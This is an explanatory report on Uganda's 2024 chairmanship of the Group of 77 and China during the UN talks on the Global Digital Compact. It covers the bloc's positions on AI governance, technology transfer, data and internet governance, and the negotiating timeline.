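# Uganda's 2024 chairmanship of the Group of 77 and China in UN negotiations on AI and digital cooperation

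## What did Uganda chair in 2024, and what mandate did the Kampala summit set?

The Group of 77 and China is the largest bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. Its members negotiate from common positions, mostly on economic and development questions. Uganda chaired the group from January 2024 to January 2025. During that year UN member states negotiated the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that also covers artificial intelligence, and Uganda's diplomats spoke for most of the world's countries in those talks.

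Seventy-seven developing countries founded the group on 15 June 1964, when they signed a joint declaration at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. By its own count, the Group of 77 now has 134 members, and it keeps the original name for historical reasons. That is more than two-thirds of the UN's 193 member states, each of which has one vote in the General Assembly. About 80 percent of the world's people live in the group's countries, according to Global Issues' *Guterres urges G-77 and China to drive momentum for global governance reform* (2024). IISD, a think tank that reports on UN meetings, gave a slightly different count of 135 members in January 2024.

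### Where China stands

Sources differ on whether China is a member of the Group of 77. The group's 2022 background page gives the membership as 133 states plus China. It also allows only one type of membership, with no observers or guests, which would make China one of 134 members. *G77, NAM work* (2024), a report in the Ugandan daily New Vision, describes China as a non-member that cooperates with the bloc. China's own wording is closer to New Vision's. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 21, 2024* (2024), the spokesman calls China the group's "closest cooperation partner".

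*Die G77 und der schwierige globale Dialog in den UN* (Novoselova and Baumann, 2026), which draws on interviews with diplomats from the Group of 77 and from Western states, reports that China was a fairly reserved member until Xi Jinping became president and can now shift the group's direction. China works mostly behind the scenes, gets other countries to put forward its positions, and can get members to change theirs. Many members know that Chinese interests on climate and debt are often opposed to their own. Smaller countries feel the pressure but stay because the group still backs some of their proposals even when it blocks others, according to The Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024). These accounts rest on what diplomats told researchers in confidence, so they indicate China's general influence but cannot show which sentences in a group text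 came from Beijing.

### What a Chair can and cannot do

The chairmanship rotates every year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The Group of 77 lists Cuba as Chair for 2023, Uganda for 2024 and Iraq for 2025. The Chair is officially the group's highest political body, acts as its spokesman and coordinates its work. Novoselova and Baumann found that it has little formal authority beyond that. It convenes and moderates meetings, and how much more it can do depends heavily on the ambassador's personality. Delegates negotiate the group's positions among themselves.

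The group works by consensus, a rule its ministers fixed in 1979. Consensus means that no member still objects, even if not every member agrees. A Chair therefore cannot outvote a member that objects. It also cannot bind members afterwards, and they continue to speak for themselves. At the Kampala summit, for example, the Philippine technology secretary, Ivan John Uy, made his own call for a Compact that would promote digital inclusion, innovation and interoperability (Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs, *Philippines renews Commitment to G77 and Developing Countries' agenda at South Summit*, 2024).

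Members have to attend the group's meetings to influence its position. Novoselova and Baumann found no procedure for sending written comments and no minutes for absent members to read. Their sources estimated that between ten and thirty countries actively shape positions. Without minutes, the main direct evidence outsiders have of what the group wanted in 2024 is the statements that the Chair read aloud. These give the position members reached but rarely show who pushed for a sentence or who gave way.

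Novoselova and Baumann credit South Africa, which chaired the G77 in 2015, with a decisive part in getting the 2030 Agenda adopted, the UN's fifteen-year development plan with 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). They attribute this to South Africa's inclusive, level-headed leadership and its willingness to talk to the Global North, a spirit they think has been missing in recent years. They list Uganda among recent Chairs with strained relations with the North, along with Cuba, Pakistan and Palestine. That judgment covers several chairmanships, and it would take evidence from the 2024 talks to show whether it fits Uganda.

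### Uganda's team and its priorities

Uganda chaired the group for the first time in 2024, as Ambassador Adonia Ayebare recalled when he handed the post to Iraq on 13 January 2025 (Ayebare, 2025, *Statement Delivered by H.E. Ambassador Adonia Ayebare*). President Yoweri Museveni headed the chairmanship, and Ayebare, Uganda's Permanent Representative to the UN, led the team in New York. *H.E President Museveni takes over Chairmanship of G77 + China*, on the website of the NRM, Uganda's ruling party, describes how Museveni took over from Cuba's vice-president, Salvador Valdés Mesa, at the Kampala summit.

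Two of Ayebare's colleagues did much of the speaking on digital matters. Godfrey Kwoba, the deputy permanent representative, addressed the first consultations on the Compact on 12 February 2024. Marvin Ikondere, a third secretary (a junior diplomatic rank), delivered the group's statements on the Pact's science and technology chapter on 7 February, on the outline of the Compact on 29 February and on its first revision on 16 May.

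This team had many other responsibilities. In the same week of January, Uganda began a three-year term as chair of the Non-Aligned Movement, an association of states outside the major power blocs. The agenda for Ayebare's first meeting as G77 chair included the Summit of the Future, climate talks, development finance, and UN conferences on small islands and on landlocked countries. He promised "transparency, cohesion, and solidarity", according to UG Diplomat's *Ambassador Adonia outlines vision as he chairs first G77+China meeting*.

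Digital policy was among Uganda's priorities, but not near the top. In his Kampala speech, *Address by H.E. Yoweri Kaguta Museveni, President of the Republic of Uganda*, Museveni (2024) pledged to promote faster work on the 2030 Agenda, climate action and biodiversity, tax cooperation, development finance, the fight against illicit financial flows and, last, "strengthening digital cooperation". He also named the digital divide as one of four urgent global problems and information technology as one of four sectors Uganda was counting on for jobs. He mentioned neither AI nor the Compact. He included the Summit of the Future, where the Compact was due for adoption, only in a long list of UN meetings.

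### The agreements under negotiation

The General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a political agreement, at the Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024. The South Centre's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China on the Pact* describes it as a negotiated declaration of agreed actions, with two annexes. One annex, the Global Digital Compact, sets out commitments on digital cooperation, data and AI governance. The other is a Declaration on Future Generations.

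Two ambassadors, called co-facilitators, drafted each text and ran its negotiation. Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia co-facilitated the Compact, and ambassadors from Namibia and Germany co-facilitated the Pact. Late in a negotiation, co-facilitators can put a draft under a silence procedure, in which they circulate it with a deadline and it counts as agreed unless a state objects in time. If a state objects, or "breaks silence", the talks usually reopen.

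In its positions, the group repeatedly refers to the outcomes of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. These outcomes, including the Geneva Plan of Action and the Tunis Agenda, are the earlier UN basis for internet governance. The General Assembly was due to hold a twenty-year review of WSIS in 2025, so states negotiating the Compact already expected a second digital negotiation.

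### The Kampala summit

The South Summit, a meeting of heads of state and government, is the Group of 77's supreme decision-making body. Before Kampala it had met only twice, in Havana in 2000 and in Doha in 2005. The group had planned the third summit for the second half of 2020, but it took place on 21 and 22 January 2024, under the theme "Leaving No One Behind".

The Group of 77's *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024), agreed by the group's leaders, has 156 paragraphs. It opens with Palestine, sanctions and the state of multilateralism, then covers debt, development finance, trade and climate at length. Twelve paragraphs (92 to 94 and 103 to 111) deal directly with digital questions. They are the nearest thing to a mandate that Uganda's negotiators had from the leaders, but a loose one. They set out what the members wanted without ranking it or specifying what Uganda should insist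 on or could concede.

In their boldest proposal, in paragraph 103, the leaders wanted states to consider an "international technology framework", including the Compact, that would give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies and direct global research towards breakthroughs useful for the SDGs. They left almost everything about it open, including which technologies it would cover, who would pay, and who would grant access, given that private companies own much of the valuable technology. Paragraph 91 adds a little detail. There the leaders asked for faster transfer of technology and know-how to developing countries on favourable terms, including concessional and preferential ones. In paragraph 97 they urged developed countries to supply "means of implementation", the UN's term for the money, technology and training that let poorer countries carry out what they have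 agreed to.

Paragraph 106 is the most confrontational of the twelve. The leaders rejected technological monopolies and said that states dominant in information technology should not use their lead as "tools for containment and suppression" of other states' development. They named no country, but the passage brings to mind the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022 and whose embargo on Cuba the leaders condemned elsewhere in the document.

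Paragraphs 93 and 94 have quite a different tone. They deal with digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, on which governments and companies can build services. The leaders agreed that countries should invest more in it, and saw a role for the state, private firms, open standards and open-source software. They also recognised the importance of "data free flow" for making these systems work together across borders. But the efforts are voluntary, and data should flow in keeping with the applicable legal frameworks, so a government that restricts data leaving its territory could sign without changing its laws.

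On data governance more broadly, the leaders acknowledged in paragraph 105 that no multilaterally agreed approach exists. They called for a global response in which all countries take part as equals, and for more harmonised rules, but did not settle whose rules the others should move towards. Paragraphs 107 and 108 are about building capacity through more support for developing countries to take part in e-commerce and the digital economy, and more investment in connectivity, education and skills.

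The leaders wanted the Compact to serve the 2030 Agenda and respond to developing countries' technology needs (paragraph 92). They wanted states to negotiate it in an open, transparent and inclusive intergovernmental process (109). They also wanted it to build on WSIS, in particular the Tunis Agenda and the Geneva Plan of Action, and on the Internet Governance Forum, the annual UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy (110). One practical reason to build on WSIS is that the Tunis Agenda recognises the special funding needs of the developing world, which a Compact written from scratch might not do. The group's leaders had pointed to this recognition at their Havana summit in 2023.

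### One clause on artificial intelligence

AI comes up once in the 156 paragraphs, at the end of paragraph 104. Most of that paragraph is about digital divides and affordable, reliable connectivity, including for remote and rural communities. The leaders urged creating the conditions for this, and added that those conditions should also ensure "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence".

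The clause applies "equitable" to the development of AI as well as to access and use, so the leaders were asking for a share in making the technology, not only in using it. "Ethical" and "reliable" are the closest the clause comes to AI safety. It doesn't mention computing power, training data or military uses, or specify which institution should govern AI or how. The Compact later launched two UN processes, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, but negotiators could not have derived a position on either from this clause.

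UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the summit that a new UN expert body had already made preliminary recommendations on the global governance of AI, according to a short report by CSR Egypt, and he called for the adoption of the Compact in September. The leaders' text included neither point.

### What came from Havana and what Kampala added

Much of the Kampala summit's digital language came from the Group of 77's *Havana Declaration on Current Development Challenges* (2023), adopted the previous September at a summit on science and technology under Cuba's chairmanship. In paragraph 90, the Kampala leaders welcomed the declaration as a statement of the group's positions, and they reused parts of it word for word.

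| Subject | Havana, September 2023 | Kampala, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Final clause of paragraph 31 | Same clause, at the end of paragraph 104 |
| Technological monopolies | Paragraph 10 | Same wording, paragraph 106 |
| Technology framework with preferential access | Paragraph 39, which also covers productive capacities and an end to discriminatory restrictions | Paragraph 103, without productive capacities; the restrictions are now in paragraph 92 |
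| Limits on access to information technology | Paragraph 33: there should be none for developing countries | No matching paragraph |
| WSIS | Paragraph 15: the Geneva and Tunis texts "shall lay down the guiding principles" for digital cooperation | Paragraph 110: the Compact "should build upon" WSIS and other forums |
| Digital public infrastructure | None | Paragraphs 93 and 94 |
| Data flows and data governance | None | Paragraphs 94 and 105 |

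At Kampala, the group's leaders kept the Havana declaration's AI clause unchanged and added nothing else on AI, although the subject had risen fast on other diplomatic agendas between September and January. The clause's position in the Havana text makes it easy to overlook, and Digital Watch's *Havana declaration* wrongly reported that the declaration did not mention AI.

The Kampala wording on WSIS was somewhat softer than Havana's. The Havana declaration would have made the Geneva and Tunis texts the source of principles for all digital cooperation, whereas a Compact that "builds upon" them can also go beyond them. The Kampala leaders also asked that the Compact take into account the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which the Havana declaration does not mention.

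Digital public infrastructure is the clearest addition to the Kampala text. India had championed the idea during its G20 presidency and secured a place for it in the declaration of the New Delhi summit of 9 and 10 September 2023, less than a week before the Havana summit. Digital Watch suggested that diplomats may have lacked the time to carry it over into the Havana text, or that China may have opposed it. The first explanation seems more likely because the Kampala document needed consensus and included the idea, although China could have dropped an objection by then.

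"Added" here means added since Havana. The group's foreign ministers also met in New York in late September 2023, where China's ambassador congratulated Uganda on its coming chairmanship (Zhang (2023), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Zhang Jun*), and some of the Kampala language may come from other texts of that year. Paragraph 105, on data governance, begins with "We recognize" and then switches to "stresses", a small sign that it was copied from a document written in the third person.

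### A small secretariat

The outcome document assigns only one task to the Chair by name, and that task is unrelated to digital policy. In paragraph 152, the leaders asked the Chair to set up a working group, open to all members, to study how to strengthen the G77 and its secretariat. They wanted "innovative approaches" to the secretariat's funding and staffing needs. They also asked for a report to the annual meeting of foreign ministers "at an appropriate time", but set no deadline.

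The secretariat is a permanent office at UN headquarters that supports the Chair and follows up the group's decisions. The Group of 77 calls it "compact", and members' annual contributions fund it. The leaders commissioned a study of its resources and personnel, which suggests that these were insufficient. In paragraph 88 they also asked the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, to look for ways to support those countries better in multilateral negotiations. Novoselova and Baumann found that many of the smaller members lack the staff to work through UN reports and compare them with their national interests. Those members' missions could not make up for a small secretariat. For a new and technical subject like AI, on which the leaders had agreed a single clause, most of the preparation would fall to Uganda's own diplomats and the few members with experts to spare.

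## What did Uganda ask for on AI and digital issues on the group's behalf?

Uganda's diplomats delivered four statements on the Compact for the group between February and May 2024. They responded to the co-facilitators' roadmap and issues paper on 12 February, outline on 29 February, zero draft (the first full text) on 5 April and first revision on 16 May. Only the first three statements contain real demands. On 16 May the Group of 77 welcomed the cut from more than 70 pages to 13, noted an effort to include several of its points and said it would have to examine the draft more closely, but didn't mention AI, data or technology transfer. The statements therefore show what the group wanted only up to early April, more than five months before the summit.

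### Artificial intelligence

From February to April, the group repeatedly asked for all countries to take part equally in decisions on governing AI, for the UN to lead, and for developing countries to receive training and technology. The first two demands are linked because UN leadership would give more of the group's members a say. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) points out that earlier international initiatives on AI had mostly stayed within forums of powerful states such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Most of the group's members belong to none of these, but nearly all have a vote in the General Assembly.

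On 12 February the Group of 77 said that any global framework on AI must take account of developing countries' particular needs and the UN's leading role. By 5 April the group had a zero draft to respond to. According to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), a machine-made transcript, Ambassador Milambo presented the draft and described its proposals for a scientific assessment of AI's opportunities and risks, a global dialogue on governing AI, and a fund for AI and emerging technologies. The G77 called the draft's AI proposals "a good basis" and repeated its three demands.

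Uganda also raised employment for the first time, asking that the Compact take into account the effects of AI and digitalisation on work, but it proposed no remedy, such as retraining or research. Indonesia, speaking for the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN at the same meeting, used almost the same sentence without the reference to AI, so the wording may have come from ASEAN.

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert body Guterres had mentioned at Kampala, had issued its interim report in December 2023 and was preparing its final one. On 29 February the Group of 77 cautiously welcomed the final report, saying it could include important recommendations that might feed into the Compact. The group's April statement did not mention the report, while Singapore (for a group of small states), Australia and Canada all asked negotiators to leave room for its findings.

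### Safety and catastrophic risk

The group did not mention catastrophic risk, loss of control over AI systems, accidents or testing before release in any of the four statements. It came closest on 12 February, when it listed disinformation among its general digital concerns, and on 5 April, when it asked for more equitable access to emerging technologies and "their peaceful uses".

The Group of 77 came closest to raising AI risk on 7 February, in separate talks on the Pact's science and technology chapter, when it said that governance frameworks for AI should address misuse, "including for criminal purposes". Five days later, Ambassador Kwoba used much the same passage in the Compact talks, but it mentioned the UN's leading role instead of misuse. The change may mean little, since different people may have edited the two texts, but the later Compact statements did not mention misuse of AI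 either.

The group agreed to start from a draft that included a scientific assessment of risks. But judging by what Uganda read out, the group's members worried most that other countries would develop and govern AI without them.

### Two General Assembly resolutions

In the outline that states discussed on 29 February, the AI section was marked "placeholder pending ongoing discussions". The group asked why, and argued that talks elsewhere, including those on a General Assembly resolution on AI, were "preliminary attempts" and should not pre-empt the Compact.

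The United States led the talks on that resolution. They took nearly four months (Sullivan, 2024, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*) and ended with adoption on 21 March, so they were well advanced when the group objected. The group did not explain its objection further, but UN practice suggests a reason. Negotiators like to reuse wording that every state has already accepted, because it saves them from arguing over it again. If the Compact's AI section waited for the resolution, language that the United States had drafted could become the starting point. In the Compact talks, by contrast, Sweden and Zambia drafted the text and the group could bargain as a bloc.

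In the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), states resolved to close AI divides between and within countries and to promote trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The resolution covers only non-military AI and creates no new body. It calls on states not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and encourages them to test for risks before deployment and to develop ways of labelling AI-generated content. It also contains much that the group wanted, including funding, training, access to data and computing power, and research on AI's effects on labour markets. Axios reported that the language on threats to jobs came from developing countries.

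The group's four statements contain no assessment of the final resolution, and its members decided individually whether to sponsor it. China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya did, but Uganda, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela are not on the UN General Assembly's list of sponsors. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and governments stay off such lists for many reasons, so their absence isn't evidence of opposition. Uganda's representative spoke about reparations at the same meeting on behalf of the African Group and also called for the transfer of digital technologies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

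The group's fear was only partly realized. Milambo said on 5 April that the zero draft's AI actions drew on priorities in the American resolution, and the United States urged negotiators to build on that consensus. But the co-facilitators had also drawn on the advisory body's work, and the panel, dialogue and fund they proposed went well beyond the resolution. The group did not repeat its objection.

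The UN General Assembly adopted the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote on 1 July. China led it, and it is shorter and narrower than the first. In it, states call for more training, financing, research cooperation and technical help for developing countries, and ask the Secretary-General to report on their particular challenges. They also say that countries should have equal opportunities to design and develop AI as well as to use it, which is close to what the Kampala leaders had asked for. Uganda was one of the 28 original sponsors. The United States joined later, according to the General Assembly's final list of sponsors. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

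Neither text gives the UN the leading role in AI governance that the group asked for. In the American text, the UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on AI. In the Chinese text, states support a "central and coordinating role" for the UN, but in international development cooperation rather than AI governance.

### The terms of technology transfer

Technology transfer was the group's most persistent demand. On 12 February it complained that the co-facilitators had left the subject out of their issues paper, although the group had raised it repeatedly the year before. On 29 February it asked that reviews of the Compact track whether developing countries were receiving technology, knowledge, training and finance. On 5 April it objected to "excessive caveating" in the zero draft. It said the draft went beyond the 2030 Agenda by attaching "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed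 terms" to technology transfer, and that this was "unacceptable to the Group".

The owner of a technology can refuse a voluntary transfer, and "mutually agreed terms" leave the owner and recipient to settle the price and conditions, usually in a commercial licence. A promise with both qualifiers therefore commits developed countries to little more than the market already provides. The group didn't spell this argument out, but implied it by saying that developing countries would find it hard to reach the draft's goals and targets without stronger provisions on technology and training. The help they needed to meet those targets would otherwise be optional.

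The comparison with the 2030 Agenda is less clear-cut than the group made it sound. Its Target 17.7 calls for the transfer of environmentally sound technologies to developing countries on favourable terms, including concessional and preferential ones, "as mutually agreed". The 2015 text therefore already required consent, but it also included a commitment to favourable terms and did not use the word "voluntary". The group's objection makes most sense as a complaint about the balance between consent and favourable terms. On 12 February, it had itself asked for transfer "on favorable terms".

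Among developed countries, the United States argued for the qualifiers most openly. On 29 February it asked that any call for sharing technology or know-how be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms, according to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024). Its reasons are in older documents. In *Draft resolution on “Science, technology and innovation for development”* (2018), the United States dissociated itself from technology transfer language without these qualifiers and opposed wording that it believed undermined intellectual property rights. In an undated statement on a UN website, it argued that governments cannot "pull" technology into a country, and cited a World Bank report linking better business conditions, including protection of property rights, to competitiveness. A delegate in a UN General Assembly committee record from the 2019–20 session made the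 related point that transfer without the owner's consent weakens the incentive to innovate. Companies fund research because they expect to profit from it, and governments cannot simply promise to share technology that companies own.

This is a good argument against forced transfer, but in the Compact statements the group asked instead for favourable terms and preferential access. Rich governments could provide these without compelling anyone, for example by paying for licences or funding research whose results are open to all. A correlation between property rights and competitiveness provides little evidence about such schemes. The group came nearer to overriding owners' rights in the Pact talks of 7 February, when it asked for recognition that "flexibilities to intellectual property rights" matter in future global shocks. Such flexibilities can include licences that a government grants without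 the patent holder's consent.

Both sides cared about the wording because it sets a precedent, even in agreements that are not legally binding. In 2018, the American diplomats said the language they rejected would have "no standing in future negotiations".

Uganda weakened the group's objection by sponsoring the China-led resolution, which refers twice to "the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". Its sponsors tabled it on 25 June, less than three months after the group had called that qualifier unacceptable. The US-led resolution also uses the phrase. Uganda sponsored the China-led text as a country, not as Chair, and China may have needed the wording to win American support. The two passages in that text also omit "voluntary". Even so, any negotiator defending "mutually agreed terms" in the Compact could cite a text that both China and the group's Chair had sponsored.

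### Data, the internet and sanctions

The group's demands on issues other than AI and technology transfer varied more from one statement to the next. The 16 May statement has nothing on any of these issues.

| Issue | 12 February | 29 February | 5 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Key role for the UN | International rules on data governance and data protection | Welcomes a separate section; no call for rules |
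| Cross-border data flows | Not mentioned | More cooperation, to maximise development gains | Same aim, but flows should be "orderly" and in line with international law |
| Technological monopolies | End them | Avoid monopolies in data | Not mentioned |
| Digital public goods | Promote access and use | Name them beside digital public infrastructure; protect them from unfair practices | Not mentioned |
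| Internet governance | UN-backed, with all states taking part | Missing from the outline; should go in | Clearer link between WSIS and the Compact |
| National sovereignty | States' right to set national internet rules | Not mentioned | Respect for it when the UN reviews the Compact |
| Unilateral coercive measures | States should refrain from them | Name them as an obstacle, under the principles | Wanted more emphasis on them |
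| Technology framework with preferential access | Proposed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Uganda stopped making some of the group's demands because the co-facilitators had met them. Ambassador Eneström said on 5 April that the zero draft recognised digital public goods because many contributors had asked for this. Digital public goods are open resources, such as open-source software and open data, that anyone can use and adapt. The draft also had a section on internet governance.

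On 12 February, Kwoba presented the technology framework proposed at Kampala as an example of the concrete measures the Compact needed, and restored the Havana aim of building up developing countries' productive capacities. The framework does not appear in the three later statements. The group may have kept pressing for it in writing or in private, but in public it argued over the qualifiers on technology transfer instead.

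The criticism of monopolies also faded. None of the four statements included the Kampala leaders' charge against technologically dominant states. On 5 April the European Union asked for stronger language on concentrated power in the digital economy, but the group didn't raise the subject.

The group wanted more data to move across borders, but also more control over it. Companies and researchers benefit from this movement, while many governments want a say over what leaves their territory and who profits from it. In February the group asked for international rules that reflect the interests of all countries. The United States preferred to look for specific areas of agreement and to encourage "trusted" flows. By April the group was asking for "orderly" flows. China used the same word that day, but wanted flows to follow national laws and regulations, while the group referred to international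 law. China's version would better suit a government that restricts data exports.

The group's position on the internet contains a similar tension. On 12 February it asked for a single, interoperable internet and, in the next sentence, for recognition of each state's right to set its own rules for internet use. These requests are easy to reconcile when a state passes a privacy law, but hard to reconcile when it blocks foreign networks and services. The group's only limit on national rules was that they conform with international law. It also accepted a multi-stakeholder approach, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments, within the roles that the WSIS texts give each of them. In April it stressed governments' leadership on public policy for the internet.

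Sanctions, data governance and internet governance are the only subjects in this table that the group raised every time. Sanctions can cut a country off from software, online services and equipment, and some of the group's members are under them. On 12 February the group counted sanctions among the "major structural impediments" facing developing countries in technology. Both General Assembly resolutions on AI contain that phrase but do not mention sanctions.

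### A leading UN, but few new bodies

The group wanted the UN to lead on AI but was wary of creating new UN institutions. In February it questioned the new review mechanisms proposed in the issues paper, but conceded that some review process might be useful once states had adopted the Compact. On 5 April it said that states should consider new bodies only if they fill gaps or "effectively complement or reinforce existing arrangements", citing the cost and the UN's "liquidity challenges", meaning a shortage of cash.

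Developed countries said much the same. At that meeting, Australia wanted new mechanisms only for clearly identified gaps, Japan cited the liquidity crisis, and Canada was "deeply concerned" about the number of new institutions and funds. The United Kingdom asked for more detail and discussion before the UN set up permanent structures such as the scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI.

The group's two positions are consistent in principle. The UN can lead partly through agencies it already has, such as the International Telecommunication Union, which runs a yearly summit on AI, and UNESCO, which adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The group could also plausibly claim a gap in AI governance, because so much of the earlier work had happened in forums closed to most of its members. A panel or dialogue open to all countries would meet the group's test, particularly because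 "complement or reinforce" is an easier standard to meet than filling a gap.

The test was hard to apply, and the group did not apply it in public. It called the AI proposals a good basis without saying which of them filled a gap, which existing agency should take the lead or who should pay. It also asked for a larger UN role in data governance and for monitoring of aid to developing countries, both of which would cost money. The proposed AI fund would have taken public, private and philanthropic contributions, so it might have put less strain on the UN's own budget, but the group did not comment on it separately. Because the group had not said which proposals passed the test, Uganda could support an AI panel while opposing, say, a new coordination office. A government trying to stop the panel because of its cost could also quote the group in its support.

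## How did the group negotiate as one bloc, and where did it divide?

The group began preparing its position on the Compact before Uganda took the chair. In 2023 it sent written answers to the co-facilitators' questions, with specific proposals for closing digital divides. On 12 February 2024, Ambassador Kwoba asked the co-facilitators to use those answers in the zero draft, according to the text the group published. He said he would raise only a few points because time was short.

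### One speaker, then many

For each new draft, members' diplomats in New York consulted their capitals and agreed on a statement, which a Ugandan diplomat then read out. When the zero draft was presented on 5 April, Ambassador Eneström had no fixed list of speakers but gave priority to delegations speaking for groups, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Uganda spoke first. Members who spoke later could endorse, or "align" themselves with, its statement and then add points that committed nobody else.

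On 29 February, Bangladesh aligned itself with Uganda's statement for the group on the outline of the Global Digital Compact and repeated the group's request for a section on internet governance. It then asked that the Compact's principles include digital sovereignty, meaning each country's right to regulate its digital environment according to its own values and priorities. It also called for fair compensation for people's personal data and special attention to the least developed countries. On AI, it stressed safety, security, explainability and bias, none of which Uganda had mentioned in the group's points on AI that day. Bangladesh also supported a yearly UN forum to review progress, while the group was more interested in building on existing mechanisms.

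On 5 April, China, India, Guatemala, Viet Nam, Iran and ASEAN all aligned themselves with Uganda. They supported a common text but added different points of their own. Guatemala wanted guarantees of freedom of expression and of the press. Iran wanted social media platforms to obey the rules and policies of every country where they operate. India complained that the draft did not adequately address data sovereignty.

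Members also belong to other groupings, whose priorities can differ from the G77's. Singapore, a member, spoke that day for a group of small states and said that 55 countries supported its statement. It urged negotiators not to "fall back to repeating agreed UN documents", which the G77 relied on heavily. Costa Rica, another member, called for a specific body on the research and development of technologies such as AI, while the group was wary of new institutions. These public statements showed the co-facilitators where the group's members might disagree.

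### More time, and governments in charge

A bloc needs more time than a single government because it has to agree internally before it can speak. On 12 February, Kwoba asked for enough time between readings, the meetings at which states go through a draft section by section. He was most concerned about the time between the release of the zero draft and the first reading. He pointed out that small delegations would have to draw on expertise from many national institutions. He also asked what would happen after the third reading.

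Kwoba wanted the process to remain "Member State driven" throughout, though he welcomed the part that companies, civil society and other stakeholders had played so far. On 29 February the Group of 77 asked how far these stakeholders would take part in the intergovernmental talks, without saying how much involvement it wanted.

In their letter of 1 April, Milambo and Eneström (2024) scheduled the first reading for 12 April, only eleven days after they sent out the zero draft. At a meeting on 5 April, the G77 asked them to postpone it because the draft was so detailed and technical, but Milambo closed the meeting by confirming the original date. The group evidently got its postponement, since Eneström and Milambo (2024) wrote in a letter of 15 May that the first reading had taken place on 2 and 3 May, and mentioned no session on 12 April.

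The group therefore had a month to study the draft, but it lost a round of discussion because Milambo had intended to use the May dates for a second reading. The co-facilitators gave no reason for the change in the May letter. Uganda's request probably influenced it, since no other speaker in the transcript asked for a delay and Singapore was looking forward to starting "from next week".

Ayebare raised procedure again on 16 April, in the parallel talks on the Pact. The meeting was closed, but delegations later published some statements, Raja (2024) reported in *UN* for the Third World Network. According to the Group of 77's text, Ayebare asked the ambassadors of Namibia and Germany to act as "co-penholders" and base their next draft on members' discussions and written inputs. He wanted regular ambassador-level meetings and an outcome agreed by consensus. He said the summit should not "impose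 a fait accompli" or try to change earlier General Assembly agreements, particularly those important to developing countries.

The EU's ambassador, Stavros Lambrinidis, told the same meeting that the Pact needed new commitments and new language, and that states could not "merely re-litigate past agreements". For the group, past agreements contained hard-won promises on finance and technology that a new text could weaken. Lambrinidis also mentioned "potentially existential risks", including from AI. Ayebare warned that "our own species risks being endangered", but did not connect this with AI.

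### The July draft

In a letter of 3 June, Eneström and Milambo (2024) still hoped for consensus on the Compact before the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's yearly review of the SDGs. They planned to send out revision 2 by 20 June, but the published text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), is dated 26 June, less than three months before the summit.

| Date in 2024 | Text | Step |
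|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Compact, zero draft | Sent to states; presented on 5 April |
| 2 and 3 May | Compact, zero draft | First reading |
| 15 May | Compact, revision 1 | Sent to states; presented on 16 May |
| 6 and 7 June | Compact, revision 1 | Dates set for the second reading |
| 26 June | Compact, revision 2 | Date on the published text |
| 12 July | Compact, revision 3 | Silence procedure until 16 July, 3 p.m.; broken |
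| 19 August | Compact, revision 3 | Date set for talks on the disputed passages |
| 27 August | Pact, revision 3 | Silence procedure until 3 September; broken |
| 28 August | Compact, revision 4 | Silence procedure until 29 August, 3 p.m.; broken |
| 22 September | Pact and both annexes | Adopted without a vote |

Sources differ on some of the July and August dates. The leaked copy of revision 3, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), is dated 11 July, but the co-facilitators sent it out on 12 July. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), written by the internet policy scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter for Germany's domain registry, gives 17 July as the deadline for objections. That is almost certainly a day late, because ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, gave the deadline as 3 p.m. on 16 July, and an email sent to an ICANN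 mailing list at 3.45 p.m. New York time that day already announced that silence was broken (Disspain (2024), in *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance*). Kleinwächter also dates the August talks to the 17th, a Saturday, but the 19th, the date ICANN (2024) gave its mailing list, is more plausible.

Disspain listed the G77, India, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand among those that had objected. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024), a blog post by an analyst of the talks, gives a similar list without India, Russia or the United Kingdom. Kleinwächter counted more than ten objecting states. Disspain's separate listing of India suggests that it raised its own objections in addition to those of the G77, to which it belongs.

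The group's published statements on the Compact end in May, so they don't explain its objection, but the passages that states reopened offer some clues. According to Surasky, the most serious complaints concerned internet governance, AI governance and the follow-up to the Compact. ICANN identified individual sentences that drew objections, including those on internet shutdowns and the Internet Governance Forum, but did not say who had objected to which.

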